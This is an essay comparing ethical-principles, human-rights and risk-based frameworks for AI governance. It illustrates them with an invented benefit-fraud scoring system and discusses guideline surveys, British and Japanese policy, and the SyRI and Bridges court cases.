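# Principles, rights and risk: three normative frameworks for responsible AI compared

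## Three ways of saying what responsible AI requires

Responsible AI is a loose name for the effort to decide what the people who build, sell, use and regulate artificial intelligence should do. The literature is large and mostly recent. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had listed 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines by January 2024, according to Yilma's *From Principles to Process* (2025). Legislators have since added statutes and treaties.

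Most of these texts rest on a normative framework, a structured account of what developers, users and regulators of AI ought to do and why. Two frameworks can lead to the same safeguard, such as human review of automated decisions, for different reasons. Those reasons matter in practice because they determine what happens when the safeguard becomes expensive or interferes with something else.

The frameworks fall into three families, which differ in what they start from. Frameworks of ethical principles start from values that people should honour, such as fairness or transparency. Human rights frameworks start from people and the claims they hold. Risk frameworks start from possible harms and how likely they are.

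*Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a brief that UNESCO published for members of parliament, describes nine approaches to AI legislation, including principles, rights and risks. The other six are technical standards, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), support for skills and infrastructure, transparency mandates, amendments to existing laws, and liability. A legislator could use any of these six as a means of serving any of the three frameworks. For example, a transparency mandate can express a value, give a claimant the information for an appeal, or help an inspector find a dangerous system.

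### An invented example: scoring benefit claimants

A hypothetical city pays benefits to 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are committing fraud. It uses a system that scores every claimant and flags 5,000 for investigation.

| Claimants in the invented city | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Honest, from a minority | 19,600 | 1,400 | 7.1% |
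| Honest, all others | 78,400 | 2,100 | 2.7% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

The system finds three quarters of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 3.6% of honest claimants. But honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so 3,500 of the 5,000 people it flags are honest. The errors also disproportionately affect minority claimants, who make up a fifth of honest claimants but two fifths of those wrongly flagged.

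Someone who starts from principles first notices that the gap between 7.1% and 2.7% is hard to reconcile with fairness. A human rights lawyer first notices the individual honest claimant, who may have a discrimination claim against the city and needs a way to pursue it. A risk regulator first notices the 3,500 wrongful flags, and wants to know how likely they are and how badly an investigation harms someone who lives on benefits.

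People applying the three frameworks might all tell the invented city to change its system, but they could still disagree about the change. Suppose its engineers cut the wrongful flags among the other claimants from 2,100 to 350 and leave the 1,400 minority flags as they are. Wrongful flags have halved and nobody is worse off. But an honest minority claimant is now 16 times as likely as another honest claimant to be flagged, up from less than three times. A regulator who only adds up harms should welcome the new version. The lawyer can point out that it does nothing for any of the 1,400 and probably strengthens their legal case. Someone applying the principles would find that avoiding harm is a reason to accept the change and fairness is a reason to reject it.

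### Who must act, and what follows if they fail

| | Principles | Human rights | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of concern | A value | A person with a claim | A harm with a probability |
| Who must act | Anyone involved with AI | The state first, then companies | Whoever supplies or uses the system, under a regulator's eye |
| What counts as failure | Conduct that falls short of the value | The violation of a right, even one person's | A risk above the accepted level, or a missing safeguard |
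| What follows | Criticism, lost reputation, voluntary correction | A remedy for the person wronged | Stricter duties, fines, a ban |

The first column is vague about who must act because principles are vague about this by nature. Yilma takes this point from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom a right is the ground of somebody's duty, while a principle leaves open whom it addresses and what exactly they should do. "AI should be fair" applies to the invented city, to the firm that wrote its software and to the official who reads the scores, but it doesn't specify what any of them must do, so whether they have failed is a matter of judgement.

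The principles approach came to AI from medicine. In 1979, the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for doctors and researchers: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a study of chatbots that behave like people, describes these four principles as still the most widely used framework in applied ethics. It also borrows Beauchamp and Childress's method, principlism, which involves specifying and balancing a few such principles case by case.

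A human right is a claim that every person holds under international law against a duty-bearer, the state or company that owes the person something and must answer for failing to provide it. States carry the primary duty. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Malgieri and Santos, two scholars of law and technology, describe the traditional rights-based approach as binary, in that a violation has either occurred or not. Courts allow states to limit many rights for good reason, subject to a proportionality test, but they still decide only whether a violation occurred.

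When a right is violated, the law provides a remedy, such as an explanation, a reversed decision or compensation. Courts award no such remedies for a breach of ethics, as the London policy institute Chatham House points out. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, a rights-based law, gives people concrete protections that apply however risky a system is thought to be. People have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. An organisation that takes such a decision must tell the person in writing, and the person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision by other means.

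International human rights law dates from after the Second World War. In the 1940s there was far more public enthusiasm for human rights than agreement on what they were. The Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two binding covenants of 1966 required worldwide consultation, negotiation and political compromise. Chatham House, which wants human rights at the centre of AI governance, infers that a new consensus on AI ethics would be no easier to reach. That seems right about the effort required, but it doesn't settle whether the existing consensus on human rights covers everything that AI can do to people.

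In the risk family, whether a harm counts as a failure depends on how much risk somebody has decided to tolerate. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Regulators who work this way must settle their own "risk appetite" near the start, as Black and Baldwin explain in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (2010), and political considerations often drive that choice. So the 3,500 wrongful flags in the invented city might count as a failure under one regulator and as tolerable under another. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, and Gutiérrez gives the maximum fine for the practices it prohibits outright as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

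Risk regulation grew out of dissatisfaction with lawsuits. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(2)* (2019), American tort law required injured people to prove their case after the event, which worked badly for slow or indirect industrial harms, and between the 1960s and the 1990s the federal government moved towards regulating anticipated harms. Environmental, food, workplace-safety and financial regulators later built scoring schemes that began with "risks not rules", in Black and Baldwin's phrase. In 2005 the Hampton Review recommended a risk-based approach to enforcement for all British regulators.

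Earlier risk-based schemes mostly graded firms by the danger they posed to a regulator's objectives, so that the regulator could decide how to use its inspectors' limited time when it had more rules than it could enforce. In the AI Act, the legislature, rather than a regulator, grades uses of a technology by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the legal duties depend on the grade.

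### Soft law and binding law

Soft law consists of agreed standards, such as recommendations and pledges, that no court can enforce. Binding law, which includes statutes and ratified treaties, creates legal obligations that courts or regulators can usually enforce. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is soft law, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is binding.

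Any of the three families can take the form of soft law or binding law. Peru wrote principles such as privacy and "ethical development" into a statute in 2023, although legal form may not add much in such cases. Gutiérrez observes that rules consisting solely of principles impose no specific obligations and carry no consequences for non-compliance. The UN's Guiding Principles on business are a human rights text, but they are soft law. Technical standards for managing risk begin as voluntary documents, but they can gain legal force without being rewritten. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements.

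The choice between the two is still a political dispute in Britain. A 2023 government white paper set out principles for existing regulators to consider when applying existing rules. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers now intend to seek international agreement on safeguards, partly through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, before introducing a dedicated AI statute.

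The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, took a rights-based approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. Its chapter on problems with existing protections covers legal gaps and the lack of effective remedy. On 1 December, the signatories of Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the government had missed its November deadline for replying. British discrimination and data protection law already applies to AI, so the dispute is about what a new statute should add.

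### Two meanings of "principle-based"

Regulators and ethicists use the word "principle" for different things. In AI ethics, a principle-based document is a list of values. Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 such documents in 2019 and found eleven principles. The documents converged on five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the documents did not converge on how to put any of the principles into practice.

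In financial regulation, a principles-based approach means that the regulator sets broad standards and relies less on detailed rules. The model case is Britain's former Financial Services Authority, whose approach Black (2008) examined in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* shortly before the worst of the banking crisis. The Authority's eleven Principles for Business required firms, for example, to act with integrity and with skill, care and diligence, and largely left them to work out how. The principles were binding, and the Authority had extensive powers to enforce them. They did not replace the rulebook, which still ran to several thousand pages.

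Supporters of the approach valued its flexibility and expected it to survive changes in the market, while critics thought it let firms do the minimum. After the banks failed, the critics' view prevailed in public debate.

A rights statute or a risk statute can be principle-based in this second sense. The AI Act permits high-risk systems subject to mandatory requirements, including an adequate level of accuracy, and "adequate" is as broad a standard as "integrity". The British white paper is harder to place because it combines the broad standards of the financial model with the non-binding status of an ethics code. For any text labelled "principle-based", it helps to find out what happens to a firm that ignores it.

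### Pure cases are rare

The three families are ideal types in the sociologist Max Weber's sense. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes such types as "rationalised abstractions of particular practices". Black adds that very few regulatory regimes rely wholly on principles. AI instruments are at least as mixed. Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, proposed a "rights-based" policy with five "core principles", the second of which is a "risk-based approach". Canada's self-assessment for government AI projects covers effects on human rights as well as on health, the economy and the environment. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, reads the AI Act as a risk-based framework centred on fundamental rights, which serve as legal thresholds and trigger procedures.

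If an instrument combines these frameworks, its effect depends largely on which one prevails when they conflict. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes how the state government of New South Wales, in Australia, has project teams rate the risk that remains in an AI project under each of five ethics principles. The principles serve as headings, but the resulting level of risk determines whether the project may continue unchanged or needs review, alteration or a halt. Officials in the invented city who filled in a form of this kind could enter the gap between 7.1% and 2.7% under fairness, rate the remaining risk as tolerable, and carry on. The rating alone would give the 1,400 honest minority claimants no right they could enforce, so they would need to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

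## The case for principles

Defenders of ethics principles want people to reason from principles to decisions. They claim that people from different moral traditions can accept the same principles, that principles outlast changes in technology and apply to conduct the law permits, and that designers can use them before legislators have acted. When officials use principles only as headings on a risk form, as project teams in New South Wales do, they leave out most of what the defenders value.

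People who hold different moral theories can agree on the principles because the principles sit between those theories and particular decisions. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a Kantian, who judges them by duty, give different reasons why a doctor should not deceive a patient, but they agree that the doctor should not. The principle of respect for autonomy states what they agree on without their reasons. Beauchamp and Childress, quoted in *Toward a Global Bioethics*, make the stronger claim that everyone committed to morality shares a "common morality" of universal norms, to which religious, cultural and professional codes add "particular moralities". The *BMJ* article *Medical ethics* recommends the four principles to doctors on similar grounds, as a "culturally neutral" approach with a common moral language.

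Principles also adapt because they are not tied to a particular technology. A statute on the automated scoring of benefit claims might not cover a chatbot that advises caseworkers, while a principle of fairness covers both. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, suggested that Europe might need a framework of key principles for urgent or unanticipated problems. They also argued that obeying the law is necessary but insufficient, just as a player must follow the rules but needs to do more to play well. Suppose the law lets the invented city stop payments on the day the system flags a claimant. A family without savings could miss its rent while an investigator confirms that the claim was honest. The city would have acted legally, but the principle of avoiding harm would still count against its decision.

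The case for principles is stronger because they came before most AI-specific law. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 sets of guidelines five years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Of these, 24 addressed the issuing organisation's own staff, members or other people within its sphere of activity. An engineer choosing a scoring threshold in 2018 had few legal rules written with AI in mind. These counts do not show whether the guidelines changed what engineers did.

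### Specify, balance, justify

Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are binding unless another moral consideration outweighs them in a particular case. They have no fixed order of priority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* explains, so neither respect for autonomy nor avoiding harm automatically overrides the other. Each principle also covers more than its name suggests. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes respect for autonomy as including telling people what they need to know and checking that they have understood it.

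Specification turns a principle into a rule by stating who must do what, to whom and in which circumstances. "Avoid harm" is too general to guide a caseworker. The invented city could specify it as "No payment stops until an investigator has found evidence". It could specify justice as "The system may flag honest minority claimants at no more than 1.25 times the rate for other honest claimants". The present ratio is about 2.7, so the system would break this rule.

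Balancing deals with the conflicts that remain. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts Beauchamp and Childress's example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library, but whose patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later, and whether a colleague could take the patient. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's life outweighs the promise.

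The invented city faces a harder choice if its engineers find that dropping one input, the claimant's postcode, cuts the wrongful flags among minority claimants from 1,400 to 588, or 3% of that group. The ratio falls to 1.1, but the system now catches 1,300 fraudsters instead of 1,500. The city must weigh sparing 812 honest people an investigation against missing 200 frauds. Beauchamp and Childress allow a norm to be overridden only if, among other conditions, no morally preferable alternative exists and the infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim. If the city could find many of the 200 by checking claims against payroll records, it would have a better alternative to using postcodes and should drop them. Its decision also depends on the rule it has already adopted about payments, since an investigation does less harm if it leaves the claimant's income alone.

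Justifying the resulting rules means testing them against judgements about other cases and revising whichever seems less secure, the rule or the judgement. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The city might notice that its limit of 1.25 would also forbid a system that finds people who are missing out on benefits, if that system flagged more minority claimants. Such a system would wrong nobody, so the city should narrow its rule to flags that impose a burden. Its officials would then know better what they meant by justice and could write it down for the next team.

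### A fifth principle for AI

Floridi and his colleagues on the AI4People committee applied this framework to AI by comparing it with six sets of AI principles, most of them from 2017 and 2018. These included the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report from the House of Lords. The six sets contained 47 principles in total, and the committee found that the four from bioethics covered most of their content. It placed privacy under avoiding harm, for instance, and sustainability under doing good.

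The meaning of autonomy changed when the principle was carried over from medicine to AI. Patients usually lose autonomy against their will, because illness takes away their capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI hand over some decisions willingly. Floridi and colleagues therefore define autonomy for AI as keeping the power to decide which decisions to delegate, and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. In the invented city, officials have this power over the scoring system but the claimants it scores don't, so an analysis that looked only at the officials' autonomy would overlook the claimants.

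The committee added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). It argued that people need explicability to apply the other four. They can't tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding its effects, or decide sensibly whether to delegate to it without knowing how it would act. If the system produces an unjust result, somebody must answer for it, which requires some account of why it happened. A small part of humanity designs these systems and almost everyone else lives with them, so this understanding won't come about by itself.

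In the invented city, officials can calculate the gap between 7.1% and 2.7% from the results alone, but without explicability they can't examine how the system produces its scores and discover that postcodes cause much of the gap. A flagged claimant who asks for the reason and the name of the responsible official needs both parts of the principle.

Some philosophers doubt that explicability is a moral principle at all. Jobin and colleagues cite the view that transparency is a "proethical" condition, something that helps or hinders other ethical practices without being good in itself. Floridi and colleagues' argument fits this view, since they value explicability for how it supports the other four principles. This matters when principles conflict. If explanation is only a means, the city may withhold details that would help fraudsters evade detection, provided claimants can still challenge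 their flags effectively.

### What the mapping studies counted

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 guideline documents, of which 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. The mapping studies therefore mainly record what organisations wrote before generative AI came into general use and before most AI legislation.

In Jobin and colleagues' collection, transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. In a 2020 study, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues grouped 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and transparency and explainability in 94%. The other themes were safety and security (81%), professional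 responsibility (78%), and human control of technology and the promotion of human values (69% each). Corrêa and colleagues found 17 groups of principles in their 200 documents from 37 countries. The most common were similar to Jobin's, plus reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of the documents.

These three results aren't independent confirmations of one finding, because the samples overlap. The Toronto Declaration and the guidelines of the companies Tieto and Telefónica are in both Jobin's collection and Corrêa's. The totals also depend on how the reviewers grouped their terms. Jobin and colleagues counted diversity, accessibility and redress under justice and fairness, so a document could count towards the 68 without containing the word "fair". *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews published between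 2018 and 2024. Each review found convergence on between three and ten principles, and nine of the ten reviews included fairness or justice among them.

The samples cover the world unevenly. The United States and Britain produced 34 of Jobin's 84 documents, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies. Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the sample and still found only one document from Africa and seven from Latin America. They attribute this partly to their method, which was limited to guidelines in five languages. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) discusses a related problem, which is that the people who wrote the documents were relatively similar to one another.

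Authors' priorities also varied by sector. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, found meaningful differences between the three. In Corrêa's collection, the leading principle was transparency for governments (in 89.5% of their documents), reliability for companies (87.5%) and fairness for campaigning and civil society groups (88.2%). Each sector had reason for its choice. For example, companies' customers pay for reliability, while campaigners represent people who most often lack fair treatment.

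The convergence shows that a large group of organisations, mostly in rich countries, had settled on a common list of subjects. This is useful in practice because a company that publishes nothing about fairness now has to explain the omission, and a critic in Berlin and an engineer in Tokyo can start a conversation without first agreeing on its terms. But the convergence is weak evidence of a morality common to all humanity, because much of humanity is missing from the samples, and it reveals little about whether the organisations would decide a case the same way.

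### Agreement on words, disagreement on cases

The main objection to the principles' content is that they are vague and unranked, so people can sign the same list and still disagree about nearly every decision under it. Much of the evidence for this comes from the mapping studies. Jobin and colleagues found that documents diverged on what the principles mean, why they matter, and which issues and actors they cover. The documents also left open which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

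Documents that endorse the same principle can mean very different things by it. Corrêa and colleagues compare a policy paper that ties fairness to AI providing economic opportunities for everyone with a New Zealand document in which fairness means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A government could satisfy the New Zealand definition without doing anything about economic opportunity. On accountability, most documents held developers responsible for their systems, but some also placed responsibility on users and even on algorithms. Two documents discussed by Fjeld and colleagues both count as endorsing privacy, but a 2018 Chinese white paper envisaged using AI to obtain information beyond what people had consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to become aware enough to give effective consent.

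Principles can conflict even when their meanings are clear. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers who want to remove bias may need larger and more varied datasets, while respect for privacy and autonomy gives people more control over their data. In the invented city, officials can't measure the gap between 7.1% and 2.7% unless they know which claimants belong to the minority, and some claimants would rather not tell them.

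A single principle can also lead to opposite conclusions, and people may work on the same ethics policy for years without noticing that they interpret it differently. The earlier change to the invented city's system would spare 1,750 honest people from investigation, none of them from the minority. An official who takes fairness to mean similar error rates for each group must reject the change. A colleague who takes fairness to mean giving priority to the worst-off group has no such objection, because rejecting it would put the 1,750 through investigations without sparing any minority claimant.

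Defenders of principlism reply that the objection describes an unfinished process, since principles are meant to be vague until someone specifies them. The disagreement between the two officials becomes clear as soon as they try to write a rule. They can then argue about equal error rates and priority for the worst off, which is better than arguing about whether fairness matters. Beauchamp also rejects replacing principles with rival methods. He considers reasoning from settled cases and cultivating good character compatible with principles, and thinks they support them.

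The reply works only if specification can be done well, which critics have also challenged. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* examines the problem raised by the thesis that no set of rules can fully capture what morality requires. If that thesis is right, the city will keep meeting cases that its rules decide badly, however long it works on those rules. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that specifying and balancing both depend on judgements about what is good and bad for human beings, and principlism has no theory of the good from which to make them. The city can't say how many missed frauds would justify one wrongful investigation without a view about how much each matters, and the four principles don't provide that view.

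Beauchamp and Childress concede part of this. They think no general moral theory has ever produced a complete system of norms for health care, and they accept some disunity and conflict in exchange for a usable framework. The concession is reasonable, since a rival framework would also have to compare fraud with wrongful investigation somehow. But it limits what agreement on principles can achieve. According to *Toward a Global Bioethics*, universal norms become useful only with content from particular moralities, which is where people disagree. Specification can expose a disagreement and narrow it, but somebody must still have the authority to choose between the remaining specifications, and the method doesn't determine who has it.

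### Asking users to rank the principles

One possible answer is to ask the people who will use the systems. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people (246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia) about Jobin's eleven principles. Each participant imagined one situation (a medical diagnosis, a bank loan application or a course of study) and then made eleven choices between two AI systems. Each system displayed four of the principles, picked at random and described in short phrases. The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle relative to solidarity, which was set at zero.

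| Principle | Documents containing it, of 84 (Jobin and colleagues) | Weight in users' choices (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 0.16 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | 0.14 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 0.12 |
| Privacy | 47 | 0.23 |
| Doing good | 41 | 0.08 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 0.05 |
| Trust | 28 | 0.15 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 0.02 |
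| Dignity | 13 | 0.08 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 0 |

Users and guideline authors broadly agreed about which principles rank near the top and bottom, although users put privacy first and gave more weight to trust. But the average preferences were weak. Under the study's model, if two systems were identical except that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, people would choose the one with privacy only about 56% of the time.

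Participants fell into four groups that the averages don't show. Privacy dominated the choices of 13%, and avoiding harm dominated the choices of 8%. Another 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The largest group, 47%, showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI for them, and count this as support for regulation. But participants who paid little attention to the task would have produced much the same pattern, so it is only weak support for regulation.

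Preferences also varied with the setting. Avoiding harm mattered more in the medical scenario, and fairness came first for loans. Principlists would predict roughly this, because they assume that the weight of a principle depends on the case.

The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Privacy had a weight of 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China, and avoiding harm had weights of 0.36 and 0.04. Chinese participants gave most weight to fairness and transparency. But their weights were lower for most principles, which could mean that they cared less or that they chose less consistently, and the researchers' initial test for differences between countries couldn't tell which. The Chinese participants were also recruited through a different survey company. The study gives some reason to doubt that one ranking would suit every country, but it isn't good evidence that Chinese users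 don't care about privacy.

Such a ranking would be of limited use to the invented city because the participants imagined themselves as customers who could choose between systems, while benefit claimants have no choice. A low weight for solidarity, which the researchers described partly as respect for workers' rights, is also no guide to how employers should treat workers.

### Britain and Japan leave specification to others

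Some governments regulate AI by setting general principles and leaving others to specify them. The British white paper of 2023 set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It left existing regulators to work out what each meant in their own sectors, on the grounds that they knew those sectors best and that rigid rules could soon become outdated and hold back innovation. In 2024 the government asked leading regulators to publish their plans for applying these non-statutory principles.

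Letting each regulator interpret the principles has the strengths and weaknesses of specification generally. A medicines regulator and a financial regulator can, and should, give safety different meanings. But where regulators' responsibilities overlap, their interpretations may be inconsistent. If the invented city were British, the data protection regulator would ask whether it handled claimants' information in ways they could reasonably expect, and the equality regulator would ask whether it discriminated against the minority. Both questions are about fairness, and the city could satisfy one regulator but not the other.

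The arrangement was meant to be provisional, but it has lasted. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but has put off a dedicated AI law. For now, British regulators apply the principles through their existing powers.

Japan has put a similar approach into legislation. Its government published seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019. In 2024, two ministries combined earlier guidance into voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, with ten guiding principles and advice for developers, providers and business users. In May 2025, parliament passed an AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force that September. The Act requires businesses using AI to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under it. It also directs the government to analyse cases where improper use of AI has infringed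 people's rights and interests, and to respond with guidance and advice.

The Act contains no fines for companies that fall short. Japanese ministers can therefore revise the detailed guidelines as the technology changes without going back to parliament, which is the adaptability that defenders of principles promise. Officials must rely on other statutes, such as those on personal data, to impose penalties, and people harmed by an AI system must also seek compensation under existing law.

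## The case for human rights

People harmed by an AI system in Britain or Japan have to look beyond their government's AI principles for help, and much of the law they can turn to protects human rights. Supporters of the human rights framework want AI governance to start from that law, but at present it rarely does. Chatham House reports that only around 15% of the AI principles that mention human rights use them as a framework.

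Human rights law already exists. Every state has joined some of the core human rights treaties, and in many countries the rights have constitutional force or something close to it. Claimants in the invented city can therefore object to their scores without waiting for an AI statute. They already have rights to private life and equal treatment, the city has corresponding duties to them, and a judge may be able to make the city explain or reverse a decision.

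Rights also protect people who would lose a vote. The invented city flags 3,500 honest people, a small fraction of its claimants. Taxpayers like to see fraud caught, and most claimants never hear from an investigator, so a council that stopped payments the day it flagged someone might well be popular. A flagged claimant can still take the council to court and win.

### An interest that creates a duty

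In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that someone has a right when one of their interests is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason for holding somebody else to a duty. Most interests are not strong enough to create a duty. A claimant in the invented city has an interest in a larger payment and in a cheerful caseworker, but neither is enough. Her interest in not losing her rent money to an unchecked error is much more serious, and the city can protect it with little effort by checking first. That is a good reason to say that the city owes it to her to check.

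On this account, duties follow from the interest that a right protects, so an old right can produce new duties when circumstances change. The right to private life once mainly concerned homes and letters. The same interest now gives police a reason to delete the facial scans their cameras take of passers-by. Rights therefore have the adaptability that defenders of principles claim for their own approach, and a right also identifies who must adapt.

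A few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, so no emergency or public benefit justifies violating them. Most of the rights at issue in disputes about AI, including the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly, are qualified, meaning a state may limit them if it can justify the limit. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict assemblies where necessary for purposes such as public safety or protecting other people's rights.

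Chatham House thinks human rights law permits a properly constrained facial recognition system where there are good security reasons for it. Campaigners sometimes say the law forbids all facial recognition, which Chatham House regards as shorthand for a narrower claim about systems that collect faces en masse with few safeguards. Scoring benefit claimants isn't automatically a violation either, but it interferes with their private lives, and the invented city must justify that.

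### Justifying a limit, step by step

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority that limits a qualified right must show that it had a legal basis and then pass the proportionality test. British courts divide the test into four questions, which the Court of Appeal took from an earlier Supreme Court ruling in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), a case about police facial recognition. Suppose the invented city is in a country that has ratified the Convention.

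The legal basis can be a statute or a published policy that operates within one. People must be able to find it and foresee how it could affect them, and it must limit officials' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. If the invented city relies on a general power to check claims and lets whoever is on duty set the scoring threshold, an official could lower it for one housing estate on a hunch. The city would fail this requirement, and a court wouldn't need to ask whether the system was worth having. A published policy on what data the system uses, who sets the threshold and what happens after a claim is flagged would probably fix the problem.

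The city will have little trouble showing a legitimate aim. The Convention allows interference with private life for the sake of the country's economic well-being, and preventing benefit fraud contributes to that. Identifying claimants who are likely to vote against the mayor would not be a legitimate aim.

Suitability requires a rational connection between the measure and the aim. If the invented city investigated 5,000 claimants at random, it would find about 100 frauds, because 2% of claimants are committing fraud. Its system finds 1,500. If the system's performance declined until it found only 100, it would be hard to defend, since random selection would do as well.

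A measure passes the necessity test only if no less intrusive measure could replace it without unacceptably compromising the aim. Stopping payments on the day someone is flagged fails this test. If the city kept paying until an investigator found evidence of fraud, the 3,500 honest people would receive the money it owed them. The only extra cost would be a few weeks of payments to 1,500 fraudsters, some of which the city could recover.

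The postcodes, which help the city catch 200 more frauds, are a harder case. Payroll records might reveal many of the same frauds, but the city would have to look at the earnings of 100,000 people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. A privacy lawyer would treat the payroll check as a second interference that needs its own justification, so it's not obviously less intrusive than using postcodes.

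If no gentler option works, the court asks whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. It would weigh the benefit of finding 200 more frauds against the effect on the claimant, including how long an investigation lasts, whether she keeps her income meanwhile and whether she can contest the flag. If a city had dealt with all of these concerns, the court might find that keeping the postcodes does not violate the right to privacy. The city would still face a discrimination claim, because the postcodes cause most of the wrongful flags among minority claimants.

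### SyRI: a fraud score that nobody could check

The Dutch government operated a real system with much the same purpose, called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). It linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, pensions and education. A foundation replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which added points for each suspicious indicator and flagged anyone above a cut-off. Government analysts then reviewed the decoded records and decided who warranted a "risk report".

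The government announced each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell people that it had filed a report on them. A report could stay on the register for two years, and the police could ask for it.

Several civil society groups sued in 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted much of the government's argument. They agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing undisputed estimates of between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud alone. They also said the government did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness in advance. They did not decide whether the legal basis was clear enough, because they found that the legislation failed in any case on necessity and fair balance.

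The main reason was that the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree with validated indicators, but the judges could not check either claim. The secrecy also made it very hard for people to contest a risk report against them.

The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges didn't consider this unlawful in itself, but they saw a risk that the system would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the safeguards addressed that risk. Each participating agency decided whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project before it began.

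The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

The claimants won without proving that SyRI was biased or had wrongly accused anybody. Once they had shown that it interfered with private life, the government had to justify the interference, and it couldn't do so because of its own secrecy. This is a considerable advantage for people who can't inspect the system that scores them. But the judgment does not forbid fraud scoring. The judges said that risk profiles are not in themselves contrary to the right to private life, and a more open system that used less data might have been lawful.

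### Bridges: who is on the list, and where are the cameras?

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and deleted it almost immediately if there was no match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who wasn't on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice, once in Cardiff city centre and once at a defence exhibition. He brought a legal challenge and lost on every point in the lower court, but in August 2020 he won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal.

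The police lacked an adequate legal basis. Their watchlists could include "persons where intelligence is required", which might fit anyone who interested them. Their documents described the kinds of event where they had used the cameras but set no limits on where they could use them. The judges concluded that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

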